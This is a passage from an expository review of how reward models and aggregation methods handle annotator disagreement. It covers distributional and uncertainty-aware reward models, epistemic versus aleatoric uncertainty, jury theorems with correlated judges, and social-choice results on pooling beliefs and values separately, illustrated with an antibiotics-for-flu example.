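The greeting is a less clear case than it seems, because PRISM participants didn't rate replies in isolation. They saw up to four opening replies together and rated each on an unnumbered slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). It is hard to think of a preference that would produce scores of 10, 50 and 100, but someone with consistent preferences might give a plain greeting a 10 beside three livelier ones and 100 beside three worse ones. Later in a conversation, participants rated two replies from a single model, and two short replies can be identical. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be identical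 texts on one screen, not judgments from different occasions.

The factual cases raise a more serious problem. One participant rated an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container that people hide for others to find) once at 89 and once at 15. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because nothing was wrong with the reply. They knew that, but the participant may not have. Someone who cares about accuracy but isn't sure of the rules could trust the explanation one time and doubt it the next. Seven of the eight factual cases ended up as non-attitudes, which the researchers would exclude or down-weight. Ines's judgment about antibiotics could be treated the same way, although she only needs a reference book to resolve her doubt.

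To study rewording, researchers used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing any replies. A hundred annotators had rated seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

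The largest gap came from two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator rated 100 and 0. On average, annotators rated one version 14.9 points more harmful than the other, so the wording shifted many of their ratings in the same direction. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of annotators gave them ratings more than 30 points apart. These individual differences cancelled out, which would also happen if annotators were simply unreliable. No annotator rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline of repeat ratings to subtract.

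Factual uncertainty could explain some of the reactor ratings too. Seeing that the two requests are equivalent takes some knowledge of how reactors work, and an annotator without it might think that only one of them is dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may lack the expertise to judge technical prompts. Researchers could test this by adding a note that explains in plain language what each request would do. If the ratings then converged, the annotators had been missing a fact.

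### When removing inconsistent annotators changes the result

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency in another way, without repeated or reworded questions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

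A low value means someone rates all prompts on a theme alike, but those prompts can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a question about avoiding self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 95 gets a higher value than one who rates both at 95, although the first annotator may simply be reading more carefully.

The annotators with low values also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Keeping only them leaves a stricter group, which will call more prompts harmful even if everyone's opinions are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues read the difference as a sign that unstable judgments lean towards leniency, but it could equally mean that the filter removes people with more lenient values. In a simulation with five votes per prompt, some verdicts changed whichever half of the annotators was kept. Keeping only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts,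 and keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11.

To find out which explanation is right, the developer would need annotators to judge some items again with nothing changed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 extra judgments at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would reveal an annotator who contradicts herself half the time when most annotators rarely do.

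A few repeats would not reliably separate a weak preference from none. Someone who picks A three times in four has a real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, but two of their votes will differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. If they had no preference and chose at random, two votes would differ 50% of the time. It takes more than a hundred repeats to reliably tell these rates apart for one person, so a developer who discards annotators based on twenty repeats will lose some real but weak preferences.

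### Disagreements that survive the facts

If annotators know the relevant facts, answer consistently and still disagree, the most likely cause is a difference in values. But a consistent misreading of the question can produce the same result. Suppose an annotator thinks that "better" on the form means "more polite". She will choose B every time, in any wording, and learning about antibiotics won't change her vote. Her answers look exactly like Karim's, though she might choose A if she understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about annotators who take "helpful" to mean "informative" and others who take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Asking again can't reveal these differences, so they recommend interviewing some annotators about how they understand the criteria. The developer could also add a group that gets a clearer question but no new facts.

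A disagreement that remains after annotators learn one fact may still depend on another. Karim knows that B is wrong about antibiotics, but he may not know that needless use helps resistant bacteria spread. If he switches to A after reading this, he had overlooked the error partly because he believed it did no harm. No developer can supply every fact that might matter, so the test can only show that a disagreement doesn't depend on the facts the annotators have seen.

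Information can change values as well as beliefs. A note about resistant infections might make Karim care more about accuracy in general. To check, the developer can show him another pair of answers where resistance is irrelevant, such as a kind answer and a curt one about vitamins, where only the curt one is accurate. Suppose he chose the kind answer before reading the note. If he still does, the note probably changed what he believes about antibiotics. If he switches to the accurate answer, and people who never saw the note don't switch, the note probably changed how much he cares about accuracy.

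## Reward models that predict disagreement

A developer can question annotators again about a few hundred pairs, but not about the millions of new answers a chat model writes during training. Since 2023, several research groups have built reward models that predict how much people would disagree about an answer, as well as how much they would like it. These models find divisive answers somewhat better than chance, but their predictions don't show whether people will disagree about facts or about values.

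### What a single score does with a split vote

Developers often keep only the majority's choice, so the flu votes, three for A and two for B, become one label for A, just as if all five annotators had agreed. If the developer trains on every vote instead, a Bradley-Terry model can represent the split only by moving the two scores closer together, as it also does for near-ties.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on HelpSteer2 with a model trained to predict aggregated helpfulness ratings directly. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to a clear win than to a tie. Training a chat model on such scores would push it towards one side of a dispute almost as strongly as towards an answer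 that everyone prefers.

Training a Bradley-Terry model on every vote in MultiPref still left it scoring disputed pairs much like agreed ones. Its average confidence in the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% for agreed preferences and from 66% to 58% for agreed ties. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text.

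### A mean and a spread for each answer

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the scores that different annotators would give answer A follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The mean represents how much people like the answer on average, and the standard deviation represents how far they differ. If an annotator's scores for A and B are independent, then

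$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(1)$ is about 84%.

The scores aren't independent, because someone who finds one long answer tedious will probably find a similar one tedious too. During training, the model therefore subtracts $2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$ under the square root. The correlation $\rho$ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1.

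The model also uses MultiPref's distinction between slight and significant preferences. If an annotator's score for A exceeds their score for B by at least 1.5, the model predicts the label "A significantly better". A lead of 0.5 to 1.5 means "slightly better", and a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction means a tie. The area under the bell curve between two cut-offs is the predicted share of annotators who choose the corresponding label.

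Suppose one group of annotators favours A by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another favours A by 0.4 with a standard deviation of 2. In both groups A beats B with probability $\Phi(0.2)$, or 58%, so a form with only two buttons would record the same vote. The graded labels differ sharply:

| Predicted label | Lead 0.1, spread 0.5 | Lead 0.4, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B significantly better | under 1% | 17% |
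| B slightly better | 11% | 16% |
| Tie | 67% | 19% |
| A slightly better | 21% | 19% |
| A significantly better | under 1% | 29% |

People in the first group find the answers nearly equal, as Ruth does, while those in the second have strong and opposite preferences, like Karim and his colleague.

To train the model, the researchers compare the predicted shares $q_k$ with the shares $p_k$ of annotators who actually chose each label $k$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

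$$\text{loss} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The loss is zero when the shares match. If half the annotators call A significantly better and half call B significantly better, the first set of predictions above has a loss of about 5.9 and the second about 0.8. Training therefore widens the predicted spread for answers that divide annotators in this way.

### How well the spread finds divisive pairs

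Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of model on top of Llama 3 8B and tested it on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They scored a pair as more divisive if its two means were close and its standard deviations were large. For single-score models, they used only how close the two scores were. The detection figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divisive, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy is how often a model favoured the answer annotators preferred.

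| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, older loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

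The mean-variance model gained a modest ability to detect disagreement without losing accuracy. If divisive pairs were as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, each test set held only 55 to 75 of them, which gives the detection figures a margin of error of about 0.08. The model's lead over Bradley-Terry on MultiPref is too large to be chance, but its result on HelpSteer2 is only just distinguishable from guessing.

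The classifier in the last row predicts how likely annotators are to give each rating from 1 to 5, and treats an answer as divisive when both a 1 and a 5 are likely. The researchers ran it on five leading models' answers to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them the answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the request was unclear. The classifier flagged both kinds of prompt as divisive without distinguishing disagreement over refusal, which is largely about values, from uncertainty about what the user meant.

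### Earlier versions of the idea

The older loss in the table comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, which criterion they applied, facts that only they could observe, and inconsistency in their choices. The predicted spread was therefore meant to cover many causes from the start.

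Hidden context also changes what a single score means. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with enough data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule can give a low rank to an answer that matters a great deal to a minority. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to need a grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant makes an answer worth one unit less to 80% of users and ten units more to the other 20%, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of users would still prefer the answer without it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average worth from comparisons like these, however many there are.

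They tested their models on a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the models' input didn't include which criterion applied. For each model, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the answers' means. The rest came from the predicted spreads. This share was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 on the mixture. The lower share on the mixture indicated that the input lacked relevant information, but didn't identify what was missing.

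*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction common in machine learning. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more data of the same kind would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data would fill. Lou and colleagues measured aleatoric uncertainty by a predicted variance. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they trained three copies of the model from different random starts and checked how much the copies' scores differed. They concede that the two kinds are usually hard to distinguish, and they filter out answers with a high value of either.

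But their variance is hard to interpret as human disagreement. They trained on the public HelpSteer2 data, which at the time gave only aggregated ratings and left out the most disputed pairs. Their most accurate version predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the training penalty is the squared distance between the human rating $R$ and a random draw from that curve. On average this penalty equals $(\mu-R)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, so training shrinks the predicted spread even for answers that people disagree about. A second version used maximum likelihood, which favors a realistic spread, but it scored slightly lower on RewardBench (91.7 against 92.9).

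### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a more basic problem. The formula for the chance that A beats B gives the same result if we multiply every mean and standard deviation by four, because the fours cancel, or if we add a constant to every mean. In the example above, the nearly indifferent group and the polarised group differ by exactly this factor of four, so we can't tell them apart from choices between two buttons.

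The multiplier can even be different for every prompt, because both answers in a comparison reply to the same prompt. Choices between A and B therefore can't show whether people disagree more strongly about the flu question than about another. The graded labels in Zhang and colleagues' model help, because the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 stay fixed when the scores are multiplied.

Fang and colleagues get the scale from ratings of single answers. Each answer receives two yes-or-no labels, for whether its quality clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and whether it clears a high bar $\tau_2$. If the chances of clearing the bars are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the matching numbers of standard deviations, $\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$, then

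$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2} \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

With the low anchor at −1 and the high anchor at 1, suppose 97.7% of an answer's ratings are above the low anchor and 2.3% are above the high one. Then $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is −2, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Nearly everyone finds this answer middling. If 69% are above the low anchor and 31% are above the high one, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Two anchors are enough because each answer has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation.

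In a simulation where the researchers knew the true means and variances, the anchored model recovered both. On real data, the model without anchors produced strongly correlated means and standard deviations, and anchors weakened that correlation. Accuracy often improved too. With a small Llama model and the MultiPref votes, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% without anchors to between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. But on a second test, of human preferences, two of the anchored models scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of a plain Bradley-Terry model.

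The researchers took these anchors from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, rather than from the annotators, because existing datasets seldom record whether an answer is good or bad in itself. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning from a stronger judge, since the comparison models had no access to its labels. The spread also partly reflects how one judge's scores vary. The theory assumes that the anchors and the votes reflect the same underlying opinions, and human ratings of single answers would fit that assumption better.

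### Answers with two peaks

The anchor formula fails for the most divisive answers. If half of people call an answer good, half call it bad and nobody places it in between, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both 50% and the formula divides by zero. A bell curve can't fit these ratings because it always puts some of them between good and bad.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by giving each rating on a fixed scale its own probability. The chance that A beats B is then

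$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sum_s p_A(s)\sum_{t<s}p_B(t)$$

which adds up every combination in which A has the higher rating. The method can represent an answer that people rate either 1 or 5 and never 3. The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and several peaks as disagreement among annotators, but a distribution with peaks at 1 and 5 is also wide.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) score answers using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A small network starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a score for an answer. Repeating this with new noise, 32 times in their main tests, gives a collection of scores that can cluster anywhere. They check these collections against individual annotators' ratings in HelpSteer2.

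The human ratings often formed separate clusters, about as often for correctness as for helpfulness. Annotators' ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 43.5% of cases for helpfulness and 42.0% for correctness. For each quality, about 24% of answers received both low and high ratings.

The model's scores split into separate groups more often where people disagreed:

| Human ratings | Model's scores split: helpfulness | Model's scores split: correctness |
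|---|---|---|
| Differ by at most one point | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Differ by two points or more | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Include both low and high | 63.2% | 62.0% |

Peaks are a noisy sign of disagreement, since they appear for more than a third of the answers that people broadly agree about, and they don't show what causes the disagreement. In the flu case, annotators who believe antibiotics treat flu might rate B's correctness 5 while the others rate it 1. Karim and his colleague might also give B a 5 and a 1 for helpfulness.

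The diffusion model was also worse at matching the shape of the correctness ratings than the shape of the helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues compared it with a baseline that predicts the same average distribution for every answer. The model came closer than the baseline to the human ratings on all three measures for helpfulness, but on only one for correctness. Predicting who will believe a claim may be harder than predicting who will like an answer, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

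Developers can also represent several opinions by keeping several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set in which the share of models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. For the flu answers, three out of five models would score A higher. The paper proves that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the developer will accept. But if 40% of annotators wrongly believe that antibiotics cure flu, a well-calibrated set will reproduce their mistake as accurately as it reproduces Karim's priorities.

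### How much disagreement the Bradley-Terry model allows

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, explains where each kind of uncertainty can sit. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator picks A and 0 otherwise, $X$ the prompt and the two answers, and $\theta$ the settings of a model that fits the data. The total uncertainty about the vote splits into two parts:

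$$\operatorname{Var}[Y\mid X] = \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\operatorname{Var}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big)$$

The first part is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Suppose a developer trains many copies of a reward model, and on average they give A a 50% chance. The total variance is then 0.25. If every copy predicts 50%, all the variance is aleatoric. If half the copies predict 90% and half predict 10%, 0.16 of the variance is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric. More data should bring the copies' predictions closer together in the second case but would change nothing in the first.

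Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, each answer has one true score, and only the annotator's choice between answers is random. The gap between the scores alone determines how random that choice is. The score itself can have epistemic uncertainty, because the model may not have learned it yet, but no aleatoric uncertainty. Mean-variance models let the score itself vary, which flattens the logistic curve and moves the predicted probability of each choice towards 50%. The developer therefore decides whether a reward can contain disagreement before looking at any data.

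*RewardUQ* keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and compares four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, including sets of models like Lou and colleagues'. No method was best throughout, and the choice of method often mattered less than starting from a model already trained to score answers. The main ranking rewards confident predictions that match the recorded preference and penalises confident ones that don't. This sensibly tests whether a model has learned its data, but if most annotators think antibiotics cure flu, a model that confidently predicts a win for B passes.

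### Two distinctions that don't line up

It is tempting to equate epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about facts, since information removes both, and aleatoric uncertainty with differences in values, since both persist. But the first pair of terms concerns what the reward model could learn from more votes, while the second concerns what the annotators are unsure or divided about. All four combinations occur:

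| | About a fact | About values |
|---|---|---|
| **Aleatoric:** more votes of the same kind wouldn't remove it | Half the annotators think antibiotics cure flu, and nobody looks it up | Half the annotators put kindness first and half put accuracy first |
| **Epistemic:** more votes of the same kind would remove it | The data contain few medical questions, so the model can't predict which claims annotators will believe | The data contain few curt replies to frightened people, so the model can't predict how annotators will weigh kindness against accuracy |

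In the top left case, checking a reference book would settle the question. But the reward model receives only the text and the votes, and another thousand votes from similar people would split the same way. The model therefore can't distinguish the annotators' ignorance from inherent randomness. The uncertainty is "irreducible" here only in the sense that more data of this kind can't reduce it.

The bottom right case goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose kindness and accuracy conflict in only five of a dataset's 10,000 pairs. Several copies of a reward model may make different predictions about such pairs, so the developer sees high epistemic uncertainty. If the developer then collects 5,000 more of these pairs, the copies may all predict that annotators split 60 to 40. The epistemic uncertainty falls and the aleatoric uncertainty remains, although nobody's values have changed. The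 copies might instead all extrapolate in the same way from the common cases, giving the developer no warning of the value split.

A false belief that everyone shares doesn't appear in the table at all, because it leaves both kinds of uncertainty low.

### What a model would need in order to separate them

A reward model could separate the causes if it had more to go on than votes. The most direct addition is what each annotator believed, from a form like the one that asks whether antibiotics act on flu. Let $m$ be an annotator's strength of preference for A and $b$ their belief. Then

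$$\operatorname{Var}(m) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[m\mid b]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m\mid b)\big]$$

Suppose 40 of 100 annotators think antibiotics cure flu and prefer B by one unit. Of the 60 who know they don't, 40 prefer A by one unit and 20 prefer B by half a unit, as Karim does. The total variance in preference is 0.84. Differences between the two groups make up 0.54 of this, or about 64%, and differences among people who agree on the medicine make up the other 0.30. This shows only a correlation between belief and preference, because people with different beliefs about medicine may also have different priorities. To be sure the false belief causes the disagreement, a developer would need to correct it and ask again.

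Expert labels take less work to collect, since one expert can check each answer for all the annotators. They show which answer is correct but not which annotators knew it.

Knowing which annotator made each choice helps separate mistakes from priorities, provided each person judges many pairs. Karim, who puts kindness above accuracy, will choose kind but inaccurate answers about taxes and vitamins as well as flu. An annotator who was wrong about antibiotics will choose accurate answers wherever she knows the subject. Combined with expert labels, these patterns could distinguish the two annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, no method can learn from pairwise choices how to rank answers by users' average reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that anonymous pairwise choices can't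 reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Even with such rankings, a type could be a group that shares a mistake or one that shares a priority.

Information about annotators can also mislead if the model has only one use for it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one true reward and differs only in how reliably they follow it:

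$$P(\text{picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(x)(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $x$ is background information about the annotator, such as age, and $\sigma(x)$ is a reliability multiplier, not a standard deviation. If A leads by 0.4, an annotator with a multiplier of 2 picks it 69% of the time, one with a multiplier of 0 picks at random, and one with a multiplier of −1 picks it 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe people with zero or negative multipliers as non-expert or even adversarial. If people with Karim's background tend to share his priorities, the model can attribute their votes only to a lack of expertise.

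Annotators' written reasons would supply some of the information missing from their votes, and a reward model could learn to predict those reasons alongside the scores. It might then predict that 40% of annotators will object to a claim about antibiotics and 20% will complain about the tone. The accuracy of these predictions would be limited by the accuracy of the reasons, which people sometimes make up after choosing.

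None of the reward models described here has been shown to tell factual from value disagreement, and no published reward model appears to have been tested on it. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes the closest tested model, a text classifier with separate outputs for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. When labels for annotator disagreement were added to the training data, the correlation for the aleatoric output was 0.785, compared with 0.523 for the best version without them, while the epistemic output hardly changed. The result suggests that a model can learn to keep two kinds of uncertainty apart when each has its own labels. But epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are the rows of the table, and a developer who wants to separate its columns, facts and values, needs labels for those instead.

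Researchers could run such a test with existing methods. They could plant a false claim in one of two similar answers, as Findeis and colleagues did, and write other pairs that make identical claims in different tones. After collecting several votes on each pair, they would keep only those that split annotators equally, so that the model could not use the size of the disagreement as a clue. The model would predict which pairs would stop dividing annotators once they learned the facts. To check its predictions, the researchers would then tell the annotators the facts and have them vote again.

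## Combining many annotators' beliefs and values

Whether a developer should keep only the majority's choice depends on whether annotators are voting on a fact or a value. Annotators can be right or wrong about whether antibiotics act on flu viruses, but when they vote on how much kindness should count, they can only express what they want.

### Voting on facts

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for settling facts by majority in 1785. Suppose five annotators judge whether a claim is true. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

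$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84$$

The majority vote of five mediocre judges is therefore right 84% of the time. With 25 such judges the figure is 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

By the same arithmetic, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate when each one is usually wrong. If a misconception is so common that each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of five is right 32% of the time, and in a group of 25 only 15%.

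Shared mistakes make majority votes less accurate even when annotators are usually right. Suppose that every annotator gets the same fifth of the claims wrong, and that each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each annotator still gets 70% of claims right overall, but a majority of five gets only 79% right, and a majority of a million can't do better than 80%.

Researchers have measured this effect in panels of AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges who would carry the same information:

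$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation would never make the panel worth five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the panel because the majority vote combined its judgment with weaker votes that largely repeated one another.

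Human annotators may be more varied than language models, but they all read the same two answers, so the same confident tone can mislead them all. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails when jurors all have the same evidence. Better training doesn't fully solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a basic tension between competence and independence. For example, annotators who all consult the same encyclopedia become more accurate, but they also repeat its mistakes.

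### Voting on values

Condorcet's result is a jury theorem. The main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems, according to a chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, is that one of the two alternatives is objectively correct. If no weighting of accuracy against kindness is correct, a larger majority for accuracy is no more likely to be right.

Even if value questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, Condorcet's argument applies only if annotators are right about them more than half the time, and a developer can't check that by looking up the answers in a reference book.

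Collecting more votes on values is still useful, because it measures the split more precisely. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen people put accuracy first, the share in the whole population is probably between 50% and 70%. If 600 of 1,000 do, it is probably between 57% and 63%. That share is the result, and a majority label discards it. A compromise can hide the split too. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can conceal several clusters of people with incompatible values. A reply to the flu patient that was slightly curt and slightly vague about antibiotics might satisfy neither Karim nor his colleague.

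### Agreement for opposite reasons

Two people can also agree on a choice while disagreeing about both the facts and the values behind it. Suppose Nadia and Owen both know that antibiotics don't work against flu. The open question is whether answer A, compared with B, will keep more people with flu at home or send more of them to a doctor.

Nadia is 90% sure that A will keep people at home, which she wants because clinics are full. Owen thinks the chance is only 10%, and he wants sick people to see a doctor in case they have pneumonia. The last column applies the expected-utility rule.

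| | Chance that A keeps people at home | A's lead if it does | A's lead if it doesn't | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Owen | 10% | −1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Average | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both vote for A and would call it clearly better, but only because their disagreements about beliefs and values cancel out. If they shared any belief other than 50%, they would vote against each other, and at 50% each would be indifferent. Averaging their beliefs and their values separately also gives a tie.

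The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" in a paper he wrote in 1997. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Everyone wants the bridge, but for different reasons. Some citizens expect it to sweep away the old way of life and welcome that, while others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience.

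Economists usually hold that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer, which they call the Pareto principle. Mongin argues that a preference is not by itself a reason for anyone else to act, so an observer choosing for the group has to look at the members' reasons. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for accepting or rejecting the shared preference.

A filter that keeps only unanimous pairs would keep Nadia and Owen's pair, even though a study of patients' behaviour could split their vote evenly.

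Mongin also shows that, in Savage's framework, two people agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of options if their probabilities differ at all and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders. But annotators compare only the pairs they are shown, so the result gives no estimate of how often spurious agreement occurs in preference data.

### The price of pooling beliefs and values separately

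A developer could avoid spurious agreement by asking about beliefs and values in separate questions, pooling each, and only then working out which answer wins. But this can select an answer that no annotator prefers. Suppose someone adds a friendly sentence to B that Nadia and Owen each value at 0.1, whatever A does to its readers. Each still prefers A, now by 0.7. But when their values are averaged, A scores 0.1 lower than B whether or not it keeps people at home, so the method selects B.

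A cleverer way of averaging wouldn't help. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered every procedure that meets four conditions:

1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
2. Its values depend only on its members' values.
3. When all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
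4. The group never chooses an option if all its members prefer another.

They proved that every such procedure takes the group's beliefs from a single member, whatever the others think. A developer who pools beliefs and values separately, and doesn't want one annotator to settle every factual question, must therefore sometimes overrule a unanimous vote.

The theorem doesn't show that overruling is a mistake. If Mongin is right, we should give up the fourth condition, at least for votes like Nadia and Owen's. The theorem also doesn't cover a developer who looks up the facts, because the first condition then fails. That developer will also overrule unanimous votes, for instance when all five annotators wrongly believe that antibiotics cure flu and choose B.

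The conflict remains even when people can be vague about their beliefs. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) studied groups whose members consider many probabilities possible and some more plausible than others. When each member cares about something that the others are indifferent to, the group can follow the Pareto principle without ignoring anyone only if some probability is most plausible to all of them. Even a slight difference between their best guesses can make this impossible.

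### Which unanimous votes deserve respect

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) keeps part of the Pareto principle. Its example is a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, fighting is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both want to fight. If they agreed that the odds were even, fighting would be worth −2 to each. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the gentlemen's agreement is no argument for the duel, but they don't conclude that society should forbid it.

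Their restricted condition applies only when everybody agrees how likely each outcome is under both options. If all members are then indifferent between the two, the group must be indifferent too. They assume that every member, and the group itself, maximises expected utility, and that anyone can divide any possible event into less likely ones. Under those assumptions, the condition holds exactly when

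$$p_{\text{group}} = \sum_i a_i\,p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{\text{group}} = \sum_i b_i\,u_i$$

where $p_i$ and $u_i$ are member $i$'s probabilities and utilities, and the weights $a_i$ add up to one. The group's beliefs are then a weighted sum of its members' beliefs, and its values a weighted sum of theirs.

This helps a developer who wants to pool beliefs and values separately, particularly because an annotator's two weights can differ. Someone who is wrongly sure that antibiotics cure flu can have no weight for beliefs about medicine and full weight for priorities. But the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Without further conditions, they may be negative, or zero for all annotators but one. The developer also has to ask annotators about their beliefs and values separately before using either weighted sum.

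For values, Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives equal weights from a longer list of conditions, after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Applied to annotators, this would stop anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. It would also give an annotator who barely cares about any of the outcomes as much say as one who cares intensely.

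Economists disagree even about whether to average beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) wants a group to learn from evidence as a rational individual would, which means it should reach the same belief whether its members pool their views before or after learning something new. He therefore combines beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities and rescaling them, but still adds up values.

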